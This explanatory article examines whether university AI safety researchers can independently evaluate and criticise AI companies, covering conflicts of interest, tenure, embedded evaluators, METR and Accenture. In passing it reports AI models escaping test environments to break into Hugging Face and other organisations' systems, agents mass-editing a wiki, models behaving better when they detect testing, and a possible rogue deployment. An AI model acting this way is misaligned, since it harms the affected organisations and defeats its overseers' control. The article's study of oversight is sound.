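# Academic AI safety researchers as independent evaluators and critics of AI companies

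## Who does AI safety research and who checks the companies

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour that nobody intended. Researchers do this work in AI companies, universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes. Some also check the companies by testing models, examining safety claims and publishing criticism. University researchers are unusual among these checkers because the companies do not employ them and some hold jobs that are very hard to lose.

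Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them, and the public knows them through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train a model to predict text using a very large collection of text, then train it further by rewarding answers and actions that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a model will be able to do, so they have to test it. Many models now also work as agents that use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so their mistakes can affect other people's computers.

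Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher might give a model a programming task it can pass by cheating, count how often it cheats, and then adjust the training until it stops. Others study the calculations inside a model, or build monitors that flag suspicious actions. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article on the field's separation from universities, reports that most academics long regarded alignment research as fringe. It has since become popular with students, and applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

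### Evaluation, audit and public criticism

An evaluation is a test of a model. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Companies run many of these tests themselves. An evaluation is independent when the developer neither employs nor controls the people who run it. In September 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a summary of tests it had run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release.

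Evaluators admit that their evaluations have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result.

An audit checks a company's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard and ends in a finding. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR examined that argument, using some non-public material that Anthropic supplied. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This comes close to an audit, although METR used its own judgement of the evidence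 and had no agreed standard to apply. METR has been careful about calling its work auditing, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, describes its early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots without formal commitments on access.

Public criticism is published argument or evidence that a company's product, claim or conduct is at fault. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) by objecting to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and added that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf needed nothing from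 Anthropic to write this, whereas an evaluator needs at least access to the model, and an auditor usually needs documents and staff that only the company can make available.

### Where the researchers work

AI companies pay their own safety researchers, usually in salary and shares. These researchers can have the most access to unreleased models, training methods and internal records, but access varies within the companies. Some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

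Universities pay their researchers from tuition fees, public money and grants. Most of these researchers have black-box access to the leading commercial models, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce rely mainly on donations. Companies often let them test a model shortly before its release, which can leave only days for the work. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Testers also frequently share a single connection with a usage cap and reach the cap before they finish, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). These organisations are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although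 its income is rising fast. CNBC reported that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

Government institutes are publicly funded and see what companies agree to show them. Britain and the United States set up the first ones. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, a post from the data company Scale AI, describes the American institute's pre-release testing as voluntary for developers. When Lawfare asked Christina Knight why the government needed such an institute in addition to companies and universities, she acknowledged the work of both but said the underlying models needed more research.

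Some people have worked at several of these places. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI, and Christiano later became head of safety at the American government institute. Such moves are hard to avoid because the field is small. NPR quotes one estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies.

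### How a university researcher is paid and judged

In the United States, a new professor usually starts on a fixed-term contract. After about six years, colleagues and outside experts review the professor's publications, grants and teaching. The university either lets the professor go or grants tenure, a permanent post that it can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Tenure exists largely so that scholars can publish unwelcome findings without losing their jobs. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who run most of the experiments in a typical laboratory, have no such protection.

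The university pays a professor's basic salary, often for nine months of the year. Grants cover much of the rest, including summer pay, students' stipends and computing time. Transformer reports that federal funding agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research. Many researchers therefore turn to private donors who worry about the risks of advanced AI. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on these risks. AI companies also give grants.

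Hiring and tenure committees give the most weight to publications. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, that mostly means papers at large conferences, where other researchers review each paper before the organisers accept it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and by then companies may have replaced the model under study. Researchers get around the delay by posting papers online first. They have no similar way around the preference for new methods. Running last year's test on this month's model usually doesn't make a good paper, however useful the result would be to the public. A tenure committee may therefore barely count the work of a professor who spends years on routine checks of company products.

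Students also affect a professor's standing through the papers they write and the jobs they get afterwards. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so company jobs are clearly attractive.

Computing power also limits what academic researchers can do. Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do the calculations. In 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, so evaluation may suit universities better than competing with the companies to build models. But testing is getting more expensive too. Axios reported in July 2026 that bigger security tests were using so much computing power that some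 were becoming too expensive to build.

Universities can offer researchers more freedom to choose a question and publish the answer than companies do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of this review affected which projects people were willing to start.

### How outside evaluation became prominent in autumn 2026

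On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations without permission (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

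Outsiders helped to explain what had happened. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical findings, summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. CNBC reported that METR took no payment for it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that outside researchers also found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Perhaps the simplest reason for outside scrutiny is that a company that discloses one incident in detail may still be silent about another.

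On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with some of the access its staff have. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to doing this at once, and Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commitment a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

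The comparison with banking is limited because a bank supervisor answers to a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic chose its own first embedded evaluators. They came from the consulting firm Accenture, which, as NPR pointed out, already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its products. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. It has said publicly that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

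The White House took up the idea on 29 September, when President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own assessor and negotiate what they examine.

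Within days, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that he now wanted legislation to cover testing, audits and embedded evaluators. OpenAI made agreements with outside assessors the same month.

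### The claim about universities, and two doubts

In September and early October the companies were turning to a consulting firm and nonprofits for outside evaluation. Their plans barely included universities, although Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, told NPR that academics can do this work too. People disagree about whether academics should do it, and about whether alignment researchers are worth keeping in universities mainly because they can test, audit and publicly criticise AI companies, and only secondarily for their research. A company with far more computing power than a university can hire people to do alignment research, but those people would not be independent of the company.

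That last point holds only if university researchers are independent, and there are two reasons to doubt that they are. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) raise both about assessors in general in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The first is that small organisations can come to depend financially on the companies whose products they evaluate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether auditors would lose business after an unfavourable report. Professors rarely sell audits, but they may need a company's grant to pay their students, or its permission to study a model. The second reason is that assessors may later work for a company they once assessed, and may have hoped to do so all along. In a university, this applies most to doctoral students, who do much of the testing, have no tenure and will soon be looking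 for work.

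## What independence from an AI company means

Both doubts concern conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of research on how computers process human language, takes its definition from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on their judgement and the person has a "(special) interest tending to interfere with the proper exercise of judgment". The interest can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make the judgement less reliable than usual, so a friendship or a grudge can count as well as money.

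Whether an evaluator's stake in an AI company creates a conflict of interest depends on who relies on their judgement. A safety tester at OpenAI works on OpenAI's behalf, and wanting OpenAI to do well is mostly compatible with that job. The conflict arises when OpenAI publishes the tester's results to reassure the public, because the public wants to know about flaws that OpenAI might prefer to keep quiet. A university researcher who evaluates an OpenAI model for the public has a conflict from the start if they have a stake in OpenAI's success.

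Bosten and Kleinberg point out that people can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. A judge has a conflict when her brother's lawsuit comes to her court, even if she would have ruled fairly. She steps aside because nobody else can check her reasoning well enough to be sure it is fair. Similarly, readers of an evaluation rarely know which tests the evaluator left out or how hard the evaluator looked for problems.

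Bias is an actual tilt in someone's judgement. A professor who takes a grant from Google and then judges Gemini fairly has a conflict of interest but no bias, while one with no ties to Google can still be biased, for example by sticking with a favourite test that happens to make Gemini look good. Corruption is a deliberate trade, such as leaving out a damaging result in return for a contract. Capture is a lasting state in which the people whose job is to check an industry come to serve its interests. A whole field can be captured without any corrupt members if the companies' critics gradually leave and the people who get on well with the companies stay. Companies can have a similar effect by funding researchers whose methods already favour them, which is called industrial selection.

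Institutions differ in which interests they count. UKRI's *Declaration of interests*, guidance from Britain's main public research funder, covers any situation in which another role or relationship impairs someone's judgement, could impair it, or appears to. MIT (2017) counts share options as well as shares in its policy on research conflicts, but defines a researcher's family as a spouse or partner and dependent children, which excludes a brother or housemate at OpenAI. Bosten and Kleinberg needed a measure they could apply to 58,687 papers, so they looked for authors with a company affiliation and found at least one on about 28% of the papers. Their measure leaves out company grants to professors, and they don't assume that every conflict does harm.

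### Six questions to ask about an evaluator

An evaluator can be independent of a company in one respect and dependent on it in another. Six questions cover most of the differences: who pays the evaluator, who employs them, who gives them access, who can veto publication, who their friends and housemates are, and who chose them for the work.

Payment is most worrying when it depends on the evaluator's findings. On 18 September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about embedded evaluators, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that evaluation organisations should, at a minimum, accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, and that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these organisations or have other significant business with them. A flat fee would meet these conditions,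 although an evaluator who hopes for a second contract still has a reason to please the client. Evaluators disagree about fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge for their work and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries, while METR takes no money from AI companies.

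An evaluator on a company's payroll is not independent of it. The effect of past and future jobs on independence is harder to judge. A former OpenAI employee may still own its shares, and someone who hopes to work there has a reason to soften their criticism.

A company that controls access to its models can influence even people it doesn't pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. An organisation that specialises in testing unreleased models has little work if the companies stop supplying them.

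Evaluators also differ in how freely they can publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing in October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which included SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two don't, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Companies have a real reason to want some control, because information relevant to a model's risks can also be something they regard as a trade secret.

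According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo doesn't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But, less obviously, it stops Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A silent veto would be much worse for the public, because readers can't adjust for a finding they never hear about, the way they can discount one they know a company paid for.

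It is less clear how much friendships and shared homes matter. People often disagree with their friends, and the quality of someone's published work is better evidence of their judgement than who they live with. But outsiders can sometimes find out about personal ties even though they can't see which questions an evaluator decided not to ask. Such ties are weak evidence of bias, but they deserve more weight when much of the evaluator's work is secret.

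Finally, independence can depend on who chose the evaluator. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. A company can pick someone whose honest opinions already suit it, without needing to influence the findings.

The table applies the questions to two of Anthropic's evaluators and to an imaginary professor who uses a public grant to test a chatbot that anyone can use.

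| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Professor with a public grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, though AI companies supply free computing | Anthropic | The university and a public funder |
| Who employs? | METR | Accenture | The university |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The chatbot's developer, on the same terms as for other users |
| Who can veto publication? | Nobody, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Unclear, but Accenture has weaker publication rights than METR | Nobody |
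| Who are their friends? | Some METR staff are close to AI company staff | Unclear | Depends on the professor |
| Who chose them? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The professor |

The professor is the most independent but has the least access to internal information. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams.

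### METR, Accenture and a critic with shares

METR is fairly open about its ties to AI companies. It says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this free computing and its work with unreleased models create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff.

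So METR has a conflict of interest under Davis and Stark's definition, even though no AI company pays it. This doesn't show that METR is biased, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that it isn't. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report after the review. However, one critical review can't show whether METR would have been harsher without its ties. Working in Anthropic's offices will probably also lead to more friendships between METR's staff and Anthropic's.

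Accenture has a more serious conflict. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt AI, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Nine months later, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced Accenture as an evaluator of the same product. If its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for businesses to use, they would hurt another part of their own firm. The letter's signatories wanted to exclude this kind of business tie, and they published the letter on the day Anthropic announced the arrangement. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

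Accenture is a very large firm, so losing one client would hurt it less than losing access would hurt a small nonprofit. A specialist unit called Faculty leads the evaluation work, and Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help. But Faculty belongs to Accenture, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture therefore has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

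As a critic, Jacob Coxon needs no access or permission from AI companies. He spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. At a Stanford event that autumn, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon whether keeping his OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, according to NDTV. He agreed that it was "blood money" and that giving up the shares could put him on higher moral ground.

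Coxon's OpenAI shares are a conflict of interest, but they can't explain why he criticises the company. If he persuades people to slow OpenAI down, he will probably lose money, which should make his general warning more believable. The shares would matter more if he compared OpenAI with Anthropic. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he could profit from criticism that hurt Anthropic and helped OpenAI. His OpenAI shares could also affect which regulations he supports. He hasn't disclosed how many he owns, so it is hard to judge how strong the temptation is. He also said he might go back to an AI company, so his future employment is another possible conflict of interest.

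### Neutrality, competence and accuracy

Someone can be independent of every AI company without being neutral about them. A campaigner who wants to ban advanced AI, for example, may have no financial or personal tie to the industry. Critics of the evaluators often question both their independence and their neutrality. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing AI risks. Several of METR's main funders have links to the movement, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

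A connection to effective altruism doesn't by itself make an evaluator dependent on an AI company. It may mean that the evaluator shares its funders' belief that AI is dangerous, and would find it awkward to report that a risk was smaller than they feared. This is a fair concern about neutrality, and it suggests that METR might be too hard on the companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. His complaint suggests that METR might be too easy on one company, which is a separate concern, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

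Independence also doesn't make anyone good at testing. A professor who has never built an AI agent may give a model the wrong tools, watch it fail and conclude that it is harmless. Even a good evaluator may get a wrong answer without enough time or information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on outside evaluators' time, access and information can make their evaluations less rigorous. Company staff have a clear conflict of interest but can be right about things that outsiders cannot know. For example, Anthropic found its own models' intrusions into other organisations' systems by searching records that no outsider had.

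Independence therefore has a fairly narrow benefit. It removes one source of error, the evaluator's wish to please the company. Independent evaluators are most useful where that wish is likely to affect the answer, such as in deciding whether a risk is low enough to release a profitable model. They add less when the answer is easy to check, because anyone can repeat the test.

### A rival's grant and students who want jobs

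Suppose a professor uses a grant from OpenAI to test Anthropic's Claude. The grant gives the professor an obvious reason to find fault with Claude, even if all six answers show independence from Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay or employ the professor, didn't choose them and can't veto the paper. The professor uses the public version of Claude and knows nobody at Anthropic. The questions therefore need to cover everyone with a stake in the result, including competitors of the company being tested.

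Some people might welcome this arrangement anyway, because a rival has good reason to pay for a thorough search, and if the professor publishes the method, others can check whether the flaws are real. Courts work a little like this, with each side looking for weaknesses in the other's case. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would gain much from paying someone to publicise dangerous flaws that all the companies' models share, and those may be the most important ones to find.

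Suppose a tenured professor has public funding, no shares and no friends in the industry, and publishes harsh criticism of AI companies, but all of the professor's doctoral students want to work for those companies. The students run the experiments and are named on the papers. A student who finds something embarrassing to a company might suggest one more check, a milder title or a different topic. The professor, who likes the students and wants them to do well, might agree even if nobody at a company has asked for anything.

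The professor has a conflict here because Davis and Stark count loyalty and concern for others as interests. MIT's definition of family would not cover the students, and asking who employs the professor would not reveal the problem either. It helps to ask the six questions about everyone who worked on an evaluation, and about both their current jobs and the jobs they hope to have.

### What tenure protects

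Tenure prevents a university from dismissing a professor over a damaging paper, even if a company complains. Academic freedom is the wider principle that scholars may choose their research questions, publish what they find and teach their subject without interference from the university. It covers untenured researchers too, but they have less security in practice, because a university that wants to avoid trouble can let a fixed-term contract run out, and the reason may be hard to prove.

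These protections are unusual. An employee of METR or Accenture can lose their job if managers decide that a report went too far, and an AI company's own researchers may need permission to publish. A tenured professor who works alone, on a product that anyone can buy, has about as much independence to criticize a company publicly as a job can provide, because their salary is secure and they don't need anyone's approval to publish.

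Tenure protects a professor's job, but much less of what the professor needs to run a laboratory. A company can still refuse to renew a grant or stop supplying free computing. Tenure doesn't give a professor any right to see an unreleased model, and a professor who signs a confidentiality agreement to see one has to keep to it. Students and postdoctoral researchers gain little from their supervisor's tenure when they apply for jobs. A professor who needs ten people and a lot of computing power for an evaluation may therefore depend on a company's goodwill almost as much as a small nonprofit does, although the professor would keep a salary if the company withdrew its support.

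Tenure makes it safer for professors to criticize AI companies if they want to, but it also protects professors who admire the companies or have no interest in checking them.

### Whether a strict standard would leave anyone qualified

Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that qualified evaluators would probably have had contact with the companies. That would make any strict standard of independence hard to meet. Much of the knowledge about training and testing frontier models exists only inside a few companies, and working there is one of the main ways to get it.

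A rule against former company staff would have kept METR's founder, Beth Barnes, out of the field. She had worked at DeepMind and spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. In Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. The rule would also exclude people like Coxon, whose warnings attracted attention largely because he had worked at two of the companies.

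Universities offer a partial answer to Bloomfield. Doctoral students such as Anka Reuel at Stanford can specialise in evaluation without first working at an AI company, and many flaws in a finished model show up in ordinary use. But such specialists will probably have less experience of how companies train their models, and will have met company researchers at conferences or studied alongside them. A standard of independence that ruled out anyone who knows company researchers would exclude most of the people who could do the work.

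Bloomfield's objection is strong against strict rules about people's careers and friendships. Requiring disclosure and keeping individuals away from particular cases, such as a review of a spouse's work, makes more sense there. METR's policy of weighing "required skills and potential bias" is such a compromise, though it leaves METR to judge its own staff. The objection is much weaker against strict rules about money and contracts. Experts can understand an AI model without being paid according to their findings or working for a company that sells the product they are testing. The letter from the 100 researchers set minimum conditions only on ownership, other business and payment. An organisation full of former OpenAI staff could meet those conditions, but Accenture, which has a business group built around Claude, could not.

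## The argument that universities matter for oversight more than for research output

A professor whose independence is imperfect could still be useful if nobody else does the same job better. Five premises support the view that alignment researchers in universities matter mainly as a check on AI companies:

1. AI companies do much of the alignment research that academics would do, or would do it if academics stopped.
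2. Companies and their staff cannot credibly judge themselves in public.
3. Academics are freer to judge them.
4. Companies change their conduct because of what academics find.
5. No other body fully replaces academics in this role.

If companies would not do the research anyway, universities could matter as much for research as for oversight, even if every other premise on the list is true. Two of the premises, that academics are freer and that companies act on their findings, have to wait for evidence about actual evaluations and academics' own ties to the companies. The other three are easier to test now.

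### Would companies do the research anyway?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities publish. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. For most counts, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

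Before that adjustment, the universities had 795 of the safety papers and the companies had 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Company research also increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. The premise is therefore fairly well supported for alignment research, if citations are a good guide to influence. Citations may overstate the companies' influence, because researchers who use a company's model tend to cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not they learned much from it.

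The companies published much less about some of the harms AI can do in everyday use. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to particular risks. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation, and 53 and 9 on medicine. That is about six university papers for every company paper, compared with 2.3 for generative AI as a whole. Universities also did most of the influential work on bias, such as unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races or incomes. Companies have a reason to avoid these subjects, since a finding that a chatbot misleads patients could become evidence in a lawsuit. If academics stopped studying them, companies probably wouldn't take over the work.

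But universities neglected many of the same subjects. Papers on the risky areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for made up 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers, and neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots. Companies published almost as many papers as universities on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and similar errors, 24 against 28. Only 26% of the medical papers were about safety, so the medical count also overstates how much safety research academics were doing.

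The study covers only published work, and companies may know more than they publish. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it wanted to keep ideas from competitors. A private finding can make one company's product safer, but regulators and rival companies can't learn from it. This is a reason to value academic research even on questions that companies are already studying.

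A supporter of the oversight argument could reply that misinformation and medical advice are mostly not alignment problems, and that companies do seem to cover alignment. But companies don't necessarily come up with the ideas. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a frontier AI company, argues that most promising approaches began elsewhere and companies adopted them later. Its example is AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Redwood Research pioneered that approach, so the example supports research outside companies more than research in universities. The post does also recommend a doctorate as a good way to learn to choose research questions.

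Some academics deliberately choose work that companies would not do. Raffel (2026), in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, describes a project to let scattered communities build powerful models together without a central corporation. A former colleague at Google told Raffel that the project suited a university because large companies would have no interest in it. Raffel's more recent work on the risks of AI sometimes runs directly against the industry's interests.

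It is also unclear how long companies will keep paying for alignment research. OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. According to The Next Web, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Closing a team doesn't end its research if the members carry on elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI still had alignment researchers that autumn. But the claim that companies would do the research anyway depends on their future budgets, and OpenAI closed three such teams in under two years.

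### Can company staff judge their employer in public?

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. TechBriefly (2026) quotes a farewell message in which he described a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informal promotion of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what OpenAI's researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. All three are former OpenAI employees, so their accounts are weak evidence about other companies.

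This kind of bias gives readers more reason to doubt a company's reassurances than its admissions. Readers had little reason to suspect Anthropic of exaggerating when it reported that its own models had entered other organisations' systems. But a company stands to make money from concluding that a model is safe enough to sell, and outsiders can't see what its reviewers took out.

Individual employees often criticise their companies anyway. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects blunt public posts by people who were then at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

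OpenAI fired both men and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not fire employees for raising concerns.

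The three gave a different account. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

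Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it afterwards.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI wants to look tolerant of criticism, and the three researchers have reputations to protect. As thezvi acknowledges, OpenAI may have had a good reason that it couldn't share because of legal or privacy concerns. Yet the accounts agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the dispute. Even if OpenAI's version is correct, employees now know that they can lose their jobs over how they deal with evaluators, and they may not know where the limits are. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership,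 the three asked the company to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. CNBC reported that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones, though this is second-hand.

The dismissals support a narrower version of the premise. Company staff can often express general alarm, and many do, but they have much less freedom to share the evidence behind it with outsiders.

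### What nonprofits and government institutes can replace

METR already does some things that university researchers can't do with only public access to AI models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside the companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any human knowing, and they may have had a motive to do so.

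In exchange for this access, METR gave up some control over what it could publish. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, although they had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In a later investigation, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public version left out some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By contrast, a professor who tests a public model can show readers all the evidence.

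Nonprofits also tend to be faster. METR and Redwood Research published their Hugging Face investigation about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Academics can post their results online without waiting for a conference, but professors also spend time teaching, and their students need results that will make a good thesis. Working quickly has drawbacks for nonprofits too, and the investigators called their own work brief.

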